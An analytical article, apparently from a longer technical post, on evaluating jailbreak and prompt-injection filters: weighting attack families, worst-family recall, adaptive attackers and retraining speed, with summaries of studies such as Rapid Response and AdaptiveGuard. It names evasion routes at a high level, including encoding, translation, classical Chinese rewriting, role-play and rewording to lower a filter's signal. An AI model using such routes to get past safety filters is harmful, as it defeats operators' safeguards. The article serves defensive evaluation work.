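Any average relies on an assumption about future attacks. The average in the table weights each dataset equally. Pooling all the texts instead would raise the raw probe's lead over the neural network from 4 points to 9, because LLMail and Mosscap contain 87% of the attacks. That weighting makes sense only for an operator who expects 87% of attacks to be injections in emails or attempts to extract a password. It is better to base the weights on expected traffic, as with p, than on how many examples each collector gathered.

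Worst-family recall matters more when attackers are persistent. If every attacker can try every method, the filter stops an attacker only by blocking all of their attempts, so the share of attackers it stops can't exceed its worst-family recall. Defence A would stop at most 23% of such attackers, however well it does on the known attack.

But the worst score is often based on little data. The neural network's 2-point lead on HarmBench amounts to eight prompts out of 400, which could easily be chance. A worst score also tends to fall as testers add families, so a fair comparison uses the same families for every defence. If one family defeats every defence, their worst scores will all be close to zero and won't help in choosing between them.

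A third method is to measure how far each defence falls behind the best one on each family, and pick the defence whose largest shortfall is smallest. The raw probe is never more than 6.3 points behind, while the autoencoder probe is 19.2 points behind on Mosscap and the neural network is 25.6 points behind on LLMail. This method favours the raw probe much more clearly than the averages do, and a family that defeats every defence doesn't affect the choice. The shortfalls don't show whether the best available defence is good enough, so the operator should also look at the recalls themselves.

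### The case for known-attack recall

Many attackers copy prompts that others have shared instead of inventing their own, and a prompt that works for one harmful request can often work for another. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 of these reusable jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over nine months its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so it was still catching about 94% of attacks at the end.

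These figures give a rough estimate of p. Attacks of a new kind made up about 5% of the total by the end if the detector missed all of them, or about 7% if it caught 23% of them, as A does in the model. Both shares are far below the 53% at which B overtakes A.

The true share could well be higher for other operators. The researchers took part of the collection from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and sampled in proportion to votes, which favours already popular prompts. They also left out jailbreaks written for a single request, and assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't adapt to it.

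An operator may also want a defence against one specific attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that found its guard model was letting through requests for help with gambling. The bank needs high recall on those requests, so a filter that generalises well but misses half of them would not solve its problem.

Even then, the held-out result can help a buyer choose among the defences that stop the known attack. In the two-signal model, a buyer who needs at least 90% recall on the known attack must reject B. A and the pair of filters both qualify, but the pair's recall is about 3 points lower than A's on the known attack and roughly double A's on the held-out one. If only A were available, the buyer could still choose it, knowing that it would need attention as soon as attackers changed method.

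### Attackers who respond to the defence

A tester fixes the held-out attack before the test, but a real attacker can try an attack, see what the filter blocks and change the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by adapting their attacks to each one. Fomin describes leave-one-dataset-out testing as a measure of static change in the data, and warns that a classifier that passes may still fail against an attack designed to evade it.

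A good held-out result is necessary but doesn't guarantee safety. An adaptive attacker can always use the held-out attack, so a filter that misses 77% of it is weak against anyone who finds that method. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker has to look for something else, and the test doesn't measure how hard that search would be. Defence B's 57%, for example, depends on the held-out attack having an average core signal of 2.5. An attacker who knew that B relied on the core signal would look for wording that lowered it while keeping the text useful.

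Attackers who switch methods after being blocked also change p. Suppose that everyone starts with the known attack, so the operator would estimate from past records that p is zero, and that each blocked attacker tries once more with the held-out method. If the two attempts are independent, A blocks both for 94.3% × 23.4% of attackers, or 22%, and B blocks both for 56.9% × 56.9%, or 32%. B stops more attackers than A as long as more than about 78% of those blocked on the first attempt know the second method. An operator who estimates p from old records should therefore ask whether blocked users tend to give up or try a different method.

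### Measuring how fast a filter recovers

No fixed test covers every attack, so another approach is to measure how quickly a defence adapts to new attacks that succeed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for this, using six jailbreak strategies. The defence adapts to a few successful examples of each strategy and is then tested on new attacks of two kinds. Close variants use the same version of the strategy with different harmful requests, while distant variants change the strategy itself, for example by encoding the request in another way.

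Peng and colleagues had a language model write up to 1,000 attacks per strategy, similar to the observed examples, and compared five ways of using them. The best method fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the observed examples, the generated attacks and harmless prompts. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240 on close variants and more than 15 on distant ones, averaged over three protected language models. They set the threshold to keep refusals at their previous rate, and refusals of a separate set of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

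Much of the fine-tuned guard's effectiveness came from the generated attacks. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both kinds of variant, compared with about 1.3% when all of them were used. In another method, a language model wrote pattern-matching rules. These rules cut the success rate on close variants more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their advantage on distant variants than the fine-tuned guard did.

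An attack counts as a success here only if the protected model also gives a harmful answer, so the success rate isn't one minus the filter's recall. The distant variants are still based on strategies the defence had seen, so the factor of 15 doesn't measure protection against an unrelated attack.

The models in that benchmark are now old, but later studies have developed the idea. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels after the first month. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this lowered the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining works because shared jailbreaks change gradually. It fails on completely new attacks because the detector labels them as harmless and is then trained on those wrong labels. The researchers therefore added a separate monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a language model answer known harmful requests.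 The monitor missed more attacks overall, 4.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but found some new ones that the retrained detector had missed.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the discovery step in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their small guard model flags prompts that look unlike its training data, then updates on them one at a time. Across ten types of jailbreak, it needed a median of two updates to reach its best recall, compared with four for Llama Guard. The slowest type took 38 updates, and encoded and translated requests were among the hardest to learn. The F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%.

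Two updates is very few, and the guard may have learned to block anything written in the unusual form. The ordinary prompts wouldn't show this, because they include no harmless requests in that form. The test also used only jailbreaks that the novelty detector had correctly flagged, so it leaves out attacks that would never have triggered an update.

Ming and colleagues report on a system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Once staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the guard model. By the company's own figures, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats from April to June 2026 without handing them to staff, and updates for the six threats studied in detail took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

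Because the company added these six threats one at a time, the results also include a held-out test of each version on the threats still to come. The scores are F1:

| Threat, in order of training | Original version | Last version before training on it | First version after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
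| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats helped only a little with later ones. Five earlier updates raised the score on mathematical notation by about 11 points, and training on it directly added another 28. The updates did help with close variants of the attacks they covered. After training on classical Chinese rewriting, for example, the guard's score rose from 74.8 to 94.0 on a separate set that the researchers reproduced from a published attack of the same kind. Scores on six public benchmarks stayed about level or improved over the whole series, so the updates don't seem to have damaged the guard's general performance.

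The F1 scores don't show what some of the updates changed. On role-play, nearly all of the improvement was in false positives. The original version already caught 97.4% of attacks but blocked 66.9% of harmless texts. The updated version caught 97.7% of attacks and blocked 1.7% of harmless texts.

Recovery speed also affects the choice between A and B, because p is roughly the share of attacks that arrive before the filter has been retrained on their method. Suppose attackers switch to a new method every 30 days and retraining brings A back to 94% each time. A does better than B if it recovers within about 16 days, which is 53% of the 30 days. If staff take five days to notice the new method and one day to retrain, p is 20% and A's expected recall is 80%.

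Most of that delay may come from noticing the attack. Ming and colleagues measure their 16 to 24 hours from the evidence of a new threat, so that figure excludes the time an attack went unnoticed. When they tried AdaptiveGuard on the same six threats, its novelty detector never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, which look like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted to them. Peng and colleagues point out that fast recovery is a poor safeguard if one successful attack can cause serious harm. In that case, recall on the first day matters far more than the average over the month.

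### What to report

A reader can repeat these calculations with their own estimates of p and h if the tester publishes a few facts about the comparison:

- Which attack families the tester used, and whether each was known, held out or of unknown status for each defence.
- In-distribution recall and held-out recall for every family separately, with the number of texts in each, as well as any average and the weights behind it.
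- Each defence's realised false-positive rate, and where the harmless texts came from.
- Confidence intervals for the recalls and for the differences between defences, calculated in a way that allows for similar texts within a family.
- Every change that anyone made to a defence or its threshold after seeing held-out results, with the scores from before and after the change.
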